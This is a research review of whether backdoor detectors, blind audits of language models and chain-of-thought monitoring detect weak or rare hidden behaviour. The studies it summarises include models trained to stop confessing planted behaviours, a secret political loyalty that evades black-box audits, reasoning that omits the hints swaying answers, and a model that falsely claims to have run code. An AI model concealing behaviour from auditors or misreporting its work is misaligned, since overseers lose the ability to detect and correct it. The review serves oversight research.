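A model trained more slowly can look suspicious even though its weights have changed less, because the method subtracts a clean reference model's changes from the suspect's. If the suspect has hardly changed, the difference consists mostly of the reference's changes, which is rare among the pairs used to define normal variation. Khilar corrected for this by rescaling each model's changes to a typical size before subtracting. The method then flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in the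 test. With only six clean models, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

Lelle found a larger effect when changing the rank of an adapter, which determines how many weights it has. The weight-based detector separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly (AUROC 1.000) at each of three ranks. But with a threshold set on rank-16 adapters, it missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Perfect separation within one training recipe doesn't guarantee that a threshold will work on another. An inspector can calibrate for rank, because it is listed in a file that comes with the adapter, but she may have no such record of the learning rate.

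The rank also changed how well the adapters learned the trigger. With 25 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32.

### Stronger training does not always help

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test on a small language model in which detection was often worse for triggers trained either more weakly or more strongly than usual. A detector with this pattern has both a lower and an upper limit on the training strength it can detect, so reporting only the lower limit would wrongly suggest that it reliably detects strongly trained triggers.

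Later experiments mostly found that detection improves or levels off with a higher dose. They don't overturn the early result, because they mainly varied how much of the training data carried the trigger, which is only one factor in how strongly a model learns it. To find both ends of a detector's range, experimenters would have to keep training well after the trigger works reliably and measure detection throughout.

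There is also no theoretical guarantee that inspection will detect strong reliance on a trigger. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that in a restricted class of networks, a backdoored model can be statistically almost indistinguishable from an honest one, even to someone who has all the weights.

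## Do audits of language models find weak or rare hidden behaviour?

Auditing is broader than trigger recovery. The auditor questions a language model, or looks inside it, and tries to describe any hidden behaviour, whether its cue is a phrase, a topic or a type of user. Audits can find behaviour that appears only in narrow circumstances if the auditor's tools lead her to those circumstances. Researchers have hardly tested whether audits find weak behaviour, because they usually make the planted behaviour strong and sometimes drop test models that show it only weakly.

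### How AuditBench works

Researchers test how well audits work by training a known behaviour into a model and giving the model to an auditor who isn't told what the behaviour is. The auditor can be a person or another AI system. Researchers score audits by how often the auditor's description matches the planted behaviour.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others need a cue. One such behaviour is giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and another is expressing scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific laws.

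The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents about a model that has the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop. One method trained the model to imitate answers with the confession removed. The other did this and also penalised the original confessions. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training methods gave 56 models.

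The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on every model. The table gives overall success rates for six set-ups.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
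|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many text openings, and the suspect continues them | 58.0% |
| The suspect writes the user's messages in conversations set up by a helper model | 53.2% |
| The suspect continues answers that a helper model has begun | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the suspect's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

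Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the audited model. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for document-trained models that had learned by imitation not to confess, and 22.2% for transcript-trained models whose confessions the researchers had penalised. In this harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easier group, but lowered it slightly in both groups with penalised confessions. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models given the same behaviours by several training methods, and also reports that the method strongly affects what inspectors can find.

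An audit can fail because the evidence is missing or because the auditor doesn't use it. Sheshadri and colleagues found many cases of auditors not using evidence or tools they had. When the auditing agent could ask the model being audited to continue a text, but had no helper model to write the openings, it never used the tool in two thirds of runs. In a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of programming problems, but the agent still asked generic coding questions.

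Improving a tool can also change the result. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved form of honesty steering found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in the document-trained models, while the original found 35% to 39%. The original tool's failures on those models therefore don't show that the behaviours were too weak to detect.

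AuditBench gives no false-alarm rate alongside its success rates, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) suggests that false alarms could be common. Its auditor was allowed to answer that a model had no hidden behaviour, but when it tested a Llama 70B that had not been trained to have one, it gave that answer in only 49% of trials with one prompt and 53% with another. The main false lead was a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit most models.

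### Strength and rarity in AuditBench

AuditBench doesn't vary the planned amount of training within each training method. Its four training combinations differ in how a model learned its behaviour and how well it conceals it. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strength of each behaviour by running 50 scenarios designed to bring it out and counting the share in which a second model rated it at least 5 out of 10. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than Llama without this training.

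Plotting audit success against these scores would give only a rough detection limit, because the behaviours also differ in type. An auditor might miss a subtle political preference about one country because the preference is weak or because she never asks about that country. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planting behaviours through narrow training may make them easier to find than behaviours that emerge on their own.

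AuditBench is more informative about rare behaviour. With chat alone, the agent seldom discovered that the audited model gave Anthropic researchers special treatment, and none of the activation tools helped. But when the audited model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on transcripts. Activation tools did help the agent find scepticism about AI regulation in a document-trained model. It succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words.

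In these cases the tool pointed to the cue, so the auditor didn't have to find it by chance. All three models were among those that had learned not to confess through imitation alone.

### Selecting test models for strong behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour without looking for its cue. They train the suspect on blatant examples of a behaviour and measure how readily it learns. A model that already behaves this way in some hidden context should need less training to do so everywhere. The method has four steps:

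1. Train the suspect on a few hundred examples, allowing only a random fraction p of the trainable weights to change.
2. Score how strongly it shows the behaviour on new prompts, and call the score e(p).
3. Repeat the training with all the trainable weights free to change, which gives e(1), and calculate R = e(p)/e(1).
4. Compare R with its value for a control model, or for examples of an unrelated behaviour.

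Suppose the suspect model scores 40 when 5% of its weights can change and 80 when all of them can, so its R is 0.5. If a control model scores 8 and 80, its R is 0.1, and the suspect's higher R is a reason for suspicion. This comparison can't separate the two models if p, the share of weights that can change, is so small that neither learns anything or so large that both learn the behaviour.

In a first test, Kane and colleagues built five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten attempts to make the models reveal this behaviour worked no better on them than on matched controls. Training with 5% of the weights distinguished all five from their controls.

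They then tested AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, keeping only those that met two criteria set in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than 50% of prompts designed to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its gap over ordinary Qwen3-14B had to be above 20 percentage points. Seven of 13 models passed. The method separated all seven from ordinary Qwen, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the weights could change. It did so even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviour. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, the examples were dismissive of safety checks at AI companies.

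The selection rule makes sense for a first test, and fixing it in advance prevented the researchers from dropping models on which the method failed. But it means the seven successes are evidence only about strong behaviour. The six rejected models included one that subtly favours Russian interests, one that subtly promotes itself and one that agrees with mistaken users. Some may have failed the selection rule because their behaviour was weak, and others because ordinary Qwen behaves similarly. Running the method on all six and plotting R against how often each model showed its behaviour would have given a first idea of where the method stops working.

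Even for strong behaviour, a method that succeeds seven times out of seven could still have a true miss rate of up to 35%, at 95% confidence. Kane and colleagues state that they haven't established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

Other experiments use similar cut-offs. Adebayo and colleagues set theirs at 85% for image networks. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), an audit of poisoned language models, uses a trigger success rate of 60%. None of the models trained at the lower of its two learning rates reached that level, with either 50 or 100 poisoned examples. A backdoor that works 40% of the time could still do plenty of harm, but it would fall below all these cut-offs.

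Kane and colleagues also tested a rare behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. Their own test prompts did not trigger this, and only a large automated search by another group had found prompts that do. With 5% of the weights trainable, R was 0.64 for these false claims and 0.00 for two behaviours that the search had not found, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

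The method therefore seems able to detect behaviour that ordinary prompts miss. The evidence would be stronger with a control model, since any model might learn to overstate its work more easily than to insult people. The auditor must also supply examples of the behaviour, so she has to suspect it first.

### When more training produces weaker behaviour

Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, at three graded doses, to prefer decisions that benefit people, nature and AI together. They then tested the models on scenarios in which business pressure favoured irreversible harm, with 22 scenarios at each of six pressure levels. Their score is the area under the curve of harmful choices against pressure, scaled from 0 (the model never chose harm) to 1 (it always did).

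| Model | Harmful choices at the highest pressure | Score, quick answers | Score, free-text answers | Score when told to talk green but act commercially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17 of 22 | 0.250 | 0.409 | 0.973 |
| Lightest dose | 1 of 22 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 0.068 |
| Middle dose | 4 of 22 | 0.027 | 0.205 | 0.309 |
| Heaviest dose | 7 of 22 | 0.086 | 0.232 | 0.595 |

All three trained models did better than the untrained one, but the effect was weaker in models with more training. An auditor who assumed that stronger behaviour meant more training would have ranked the three models by training in reverse order.

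Northen and Wang tried two other ways to recover the dose. The first used the gap between the quick and free-text scores, which was smallest for the lightest dose but largest for the middle one. The second compared the probabilities that each model assigned to a protective and a harmful answer. The middle-dose model scored slightly below the untrained one on that measure.

The reversed order may not reappear if someone retrains the models. There was only one model per dose, and three models ranked at random would come out in reverse order one time in six. If the models with the lowest and highest doses were equally likely to choose harm, a gap as large as 1 out of 22 against 7 out of 22 would arise about 5% of the time. Every column of the table shows the same order, but all the columns use the same three models.

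The scores also depend on how the models are run. A newer version of one software library lowered the untrained model's score from 0.250 to 0.196, a large shift given that the three trained models differ by only 0.082. Running the middle model at higher numerical precision cut its harmful choices at the highest pressure from four to one.

Dose here covers more than the number of training examples. The middle recipe gave extra weight to words that mattered for the decision and added stories about repairing harm. The heaviest recipe did the same with an adapter of four times the rank. Northen and Wang ranked the doses by how strongly they expected each recipe to train the behaviour into the weights, and that expectation could be wrong.

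The experiment is a good reason not to assume that heavier training strengthens a behaviour, though it doesn't establish that heavier training generally weakens it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) also reports that diluting poisoned training data can strengthen its effect. Suppose an audit detected the behaviour in the most lightly trained of three models but missed it in the most heavily trained. The method would seem to get worse as the problem grew if the results were plotted against training dose, but plotting them against the measured strength of the behaviour might show an ordinary detection limit.

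### Audits that vary how rare a behaviour is

Few audits from 2025 or 2026 vary the strength or frequency of a planted behaviour. A full test would give a blind auditor a series of models ranging from no behaviour to strong behaviour. An experimenter could build such a series by merging a trained model's weights back towards those of the original by different amounts and measuring the behaviour each time. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends merging as a way to make test models more realistic.

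The closest existing experiment varies the share of training data that carries the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied versions of Qwen 2.5 7B that show a secret loyalty to one politician only with a certain kind of user. When loyal examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the training data, the behaviour appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of test conversations with that kind of user, respectively.

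The audits found almost no sign of the loyalty at any dose. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of drawing it out, with 30 answers for each. When the auditor didn't know which politician was involved, none of the answers revealed the loyalty. When the auditor did know, no technique succeeded more than once in 30 answers. They also ran 100 longer Petri audits on each model. The loyalty appeared in only three, all on the 6.25% model, and in those three Petri had been given both the politician and the cue.

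These audits missed a behaviour that was strong but rare. They didn't test weak behaviour, because Lamerton and Roger diluted the data with ordinary conversations while keeping the model's total exposure to loyal examples roughly constant. The test was also small, and finding nothing in the 30 answers would be compatible with a true rate of almost 10%, even if the answers were independent.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. From the largest dose of poisoned data to the smallest, it gave its top rating to seven, five and three conversations, of which five, three and one were actually poisoned. The number of false flags stayed at two, but smaller doses left fewer poisoned conversations to find, so the share of flags that were correct fell from 71% to 33%. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with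 Auditing Agents* (2025) also found that auditing agents struggle when a little harmful data is hidden in a large training set, and recommends having the agent summarise the entire set.

A more direct test of rare behaviour comes from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by a company that develops tools for looking inside models. Goodfire trained Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then counted harmful answers to an unrelated question about a marriage. With 5% bad advice, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. To make such answers more common, Goodfire exaggerated whatever the training had changed:

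amplified = after + α(after − before)

Here "before" and "after" are the scores the model gives each possible next token before and after the training, and α sets how much to exaggerate the difference. With α at 0.3, 1 answer in 30 was harmful. An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary answers for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, but only 89 amplified answers. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, and it was especially useful when the mixture contained little bad advice.

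Amplification also exposed a backdoor without its trigger, raising the planted response from 1 answer in 5,000 to 1 in 50. This worked because the backdoor sometimes produced the planted response even without the trigger, which Goodfire notes a perfect backdoor wouldn't do. The auditor needs a copy of the model from before the training. Amplified answers also overstate how common a behaviour is. Pernice and Aranguri estimate the real frequency by blending the model with a less safe version of itself, which takes a thirtieth of the usual number of samples (*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*).

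A model's internal activity may also change before its behaviour visibly does. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models trained on 6,000 examples with different shares of incorrect data. Misbehaviour appeared in tests once that share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. But an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" was already more active at 5%, when the tests still measured 0% misbehaviour.

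The feature might have changed before the model's behaviour did, or the model might already have misbehaved, but too rarely for the test to detect. Goodfire's result makes the second explanation plausible, although it comes from a different model and different data. If 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful, a test of 1,000 answers will include no harmful ones about 90% of the time.

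## Does a model's written reasoning mention cues that sway it only slightly?

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text included every cue that affected the answer, an auditor could find hidden cues by reading it. Researchers use the hint test to check whether it does. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added hint, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. B is usually wrong, so the model has no good reason to choose it. If the model switches to B, the researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint, meaning that it gives the hint as a reason for the answer.

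Most hint tests count only cases where the hint changes the model's answer, so they reveal little about hints with a small effect. Some newer studies measure how much the hint changes an answer's probability, but they leave out the smallest changes.

### What counting changed answers misses

Suppose a model chooses B in 40% of runs without a hint and 50% with one. If B was already its most common answer, comparing the most common answers shows no change. Comparing one run without the hint to one run with it isn't much better. This test counts the model as influenced if it chooses B only in the run with the hint, which happens in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases. A hint with no effect would still produce 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%.

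Running a question many times with and without the cue shows directly how the cue changes the model's answers. For one question, detecting a rise in an answer's frequency from 40% to 50% takes about 303 runs of each version, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use such runs to work out how often a model should mention a cue. If the chance of an answer is p₀ without the cue and p₁ with it, the smallest share of those answers that the cue must have influenced is

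R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

If the hint raises the share of runs that end in B from 40% to 50%, R is 20% (10/50). If fewer than 20% of the runs that end in B acknowledge the hint, some of the influenced runs did not acknowledge it.

Bürger and colleagues removed one fact at a time from descriptions of patients with thyroid disease and measured how often Qwen3-8B still reached the right diagnosis. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses and another clinical detail at least 24%, but the model's reasoning almost never used either. This shows that a moderate influence can go almost entirely unmentioned, although a patient's sex can be legitimate evidence and so isn't a hidden cue in the usual sense.

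The study scored only facts that raised the probability of the diagnosis by more than 0.08. R is hard to estimate for smaller increases, and Bürger and colleagues argue that a fact with a very small effect may only tip a close decision, so a summary of the reasoning needn't mention it.

An early experiment by Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), *The Probabilities Also Matter*, included small effects. They inserted random words into questions for Llama 2 models and plotted how often the explanations mentioned a word against how far it had shifted the probabilities. When the task was to compare two sentences, the models mentioned influential words more often, with a correlation of 0.41 for the largest model. On common-sense questions, the correlation was only 0.08 because the explanations repeated most of the inserted words whether or not they mattered. A high mention rate therefore helps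 an auditor only if the model mentions irrelevant words less often.

A model's explanation can leave out even a cue that has a very large effect. A follow-up, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), gives an example in which adding the word "grayish" took a model from 99.8% confidence in one answer to 93.8% confidence in another, but the explanation didn't include the word.

### Are more influential hints acknowledged more often?

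*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the hint test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each hint. Averaged over the hints, the share of answers that switched to the suggested one ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

The table covers the five hints that added text. The first column is Young's count of changed answers divided by the 5,976 runs for each hint. For the second, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the third, reasoning counted if it matched a phrase on a list, and a panel of three models judged the remaining cases.

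| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, strict judge | Acknowledged, phrase list and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer taken from a stolen answer key | 54% | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| Answer that the grading system expects | 47% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 34% | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 26% | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer the model supposedly gave before | 11% | 35.5% | 68.6% |

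(The paper's text ranks the professor above the grading system for influence, which doesn't fit its own counts.)

According to the strict judge, models acknowledged the more influential hints more often, with only the professor and metadata hints out of order. Two random rankings of five items would agree at least this closely about 4% of the time. The rankings agree less closely under the other classifier, which accepted nearly every mention of the professor.

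The wording of the hints could also explain the pattern. The stolen-key hint tells the model to use the information, while the hint about an earlier answer tells it to reason independently. These instructions could affect both how often a model follows a hint and how often it mentions it.

Random answer changes may also have lowered the last figure in the strict column. Young's sixth hint added no text and only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list. It changed 186 answers, about 3%. If a similar number of the 650 changes in the bottom row were unrelated to the hint, and the models never acknowledged it in those cases, the rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

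The relation was weaker across models. MiniMax-M2.5, the least influenced, acknowledged hints in 73.1% of changed answers, compared with 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B, the most influenced. An auditor also has to read the reasoning itself, because a keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

Other experiments show that models' acknowledgement of a cue can change when its influence hardly does. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a set of emails. Overall, the answers followed the preference 43% to 58% of the time in every condition. But when the information came from a tool, every model was less likely to state that it was tailoring its answer, by 8 to 77 percentage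 points. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), steering the activations of Gemma-3 12B raised acknowledgement of a cue from 47% to 54%, while use of the cue went from 71% to 70%.

### How a hint acts without being named

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced how an unmentioned hint affects the answer. They gave a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 questions with and without a professor's wrong opinion, running each version 100 times. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the suggested answer's share by more than ten percentage points. For each, they picked one reasoning text that ended in the suggested answer without mentioning the hint, and then

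1. cut the text off after a given sentence;
2. placed the part before the cut after the same question without the hint;
3. let the model continue from there 100 times, and counted how often it gave the suggested answer;
4. repeated this for every sentence.

The count usually rose gradually over the text, and no single sentence was responsible. The hint was no longer in the prompt, so its effect must have come through the sentences it had influenced. These sentences looked reasonable enough that the model didn't immediately change direction. The word "Wait", which often marks a model rechecking its work, appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning".

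Bürger and colleagues found something similar for the patient's sex. When they added this information only at the point where the model had settled on a diagnosis, it had about 7% of its usual effect, so most of its influence had to come earlier.

An auditor who looks for one suspicious step may therefore find none. The experiment can't show whether models mention weaker hints less often, because Macar and colleagues chose only texts that didn't mention the hint. Their filter also excluded many hints with weak effects. With 100 runs of each version, a hint with a true effect of ten points would pass only about half the time.

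### A correlation of almost zero

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared whether the written reasoning acknowledged a hint with a measurement inside the model. They used the same 14-billion-parameter model, with a professor's wrong opinion as the hint. The hint had changed the answer in 11 of their 32 reasoning texts. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the 32 as referring to the professor as a consideration.

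For the internal measurement, Li and colleagues patched activations from a run without the hint into a run with it. They recorded how much of the model's original preference for the correct answer this restored, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). After they dropped two ambiguous texts, the correlation between acknowledgement and restoration was 0.006. Among the nine remaining texts in which the answer changed, it was 0.577, but with so few texts this could easily be chance (p = 0.104).

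Li and colleagues warn against concluding that acknowledgement is unrelated to a hint's effect. With only 30 texts, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.35 to 0.37. They also selected texts in which patching restored at least half of the preference, and they capped the scores at 1. Both choices left less variation to correlate with acknowledgement.

Restoration is the share of a hint's total effect that a patch undoes, so undoing all of a tiny effect scores the same as undoing all of a huge one. Even a strong correlation therefore wouldn't have shown that models mention stronger hints more often.

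### Can reasoning be faithful without naming the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that affected an answer, so it may describe part of the model's real reasoning and still omit the hint. In their tests on three small models, when a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the texts didn't acknowledge it. But replacing such texts with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so some of the reasoning had mattered. They also found that unmentioned hints can influence the answer through the reasoning, as in *Thought Branches*.

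If a text omits the hint only for lack of space, other attempts at the same question might include it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would acknowledge the hint. If c of the n runs that gave the suggested answer acknowledge it, that chance is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. For a professor's opinion, it reached almost 90% at k = 16 in one model and stayed below 50% in the other two. For hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra samples made little difference.

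The 90% figure is compatible with a low rate of acknowledgement in each text. If each text had a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, 16 independent texts would include at least one acknowledgement 89% of the time, but an auditor who read only one text would miss the hint 87% of the time. The reply shows that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. But an auditor looking for an unknown cue needs the text to name it, so she would do better to read many samples than one.

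### An experiment that could find a threshold

No experiment described here measures how often a model acknowledges the same hint as the hint's influence varies in small steps. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) provides much of what such an experiment needs. The researchers told three small reasoning models that a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was right. For each model, they used 800 pairs of question and suggested answer, and ran each version 200 to 500 times.

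For answers with an initial probability between 10% and 90%, each source raised the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a roughly constant amount on average. A rise from 40% to 50% multiplies the odds by 1.5. The same increase in log-odds would take an answer from 10% to about 14%, or from 90% to about 93%. A hint's effect is therefore easiest to measure on questions where the initial probability is near 50%.

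Changing the stated reliability of a source is a poor way to control a hint's influence. Two of the models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt said the source was always wrong. The same hint had very different effects on different questions, so an experimenter could instead keep its wording fixed and compare questions, which would avoid the main problem with comparing Young's five hints.

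A rising curve alone wouldn't show that a threshold exists. The table is based on the assumptions that a model gives the suggested answer 40% of the time without the hint, that R is the exact share of answers the hint influenced, and that the model never mentions a hint that had no influence.

| Chance of the answer with the hint | Acknowledgement if the model names every influence | Acknowledgement if it names only effects above 15 points |
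|---|---|---|
| 42% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 60% | 33% | 33% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |

Acknowledgement rises in both columns, but only the last column has a threshold, so the experimenter should divide the acknowledgement rate by R at each level. A flat ratio means the model mentions the same share of weak and strong influences, while a sharp drop at the low end would indicate a threshold. She also needs a control sentence that mentions the professor without suggesting an answer, to measure how often the model mentions a professor who had no influence.

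Detecting a small effect on a single question, such as a rise from 40% to 42%, takes about 7,500 runs of each version, so she would have to pool many questions with similar effects. She should use separate runs to group the questions and to measure acknowledgement, because some questions would show a large effect by chance. Guo and colleagues found that when one source had a large effect on a question, the others tended to as well, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.89. She could therefore group the questions by how much the professor and the friend sway the model, then measure how often the model acknowledges the dog.
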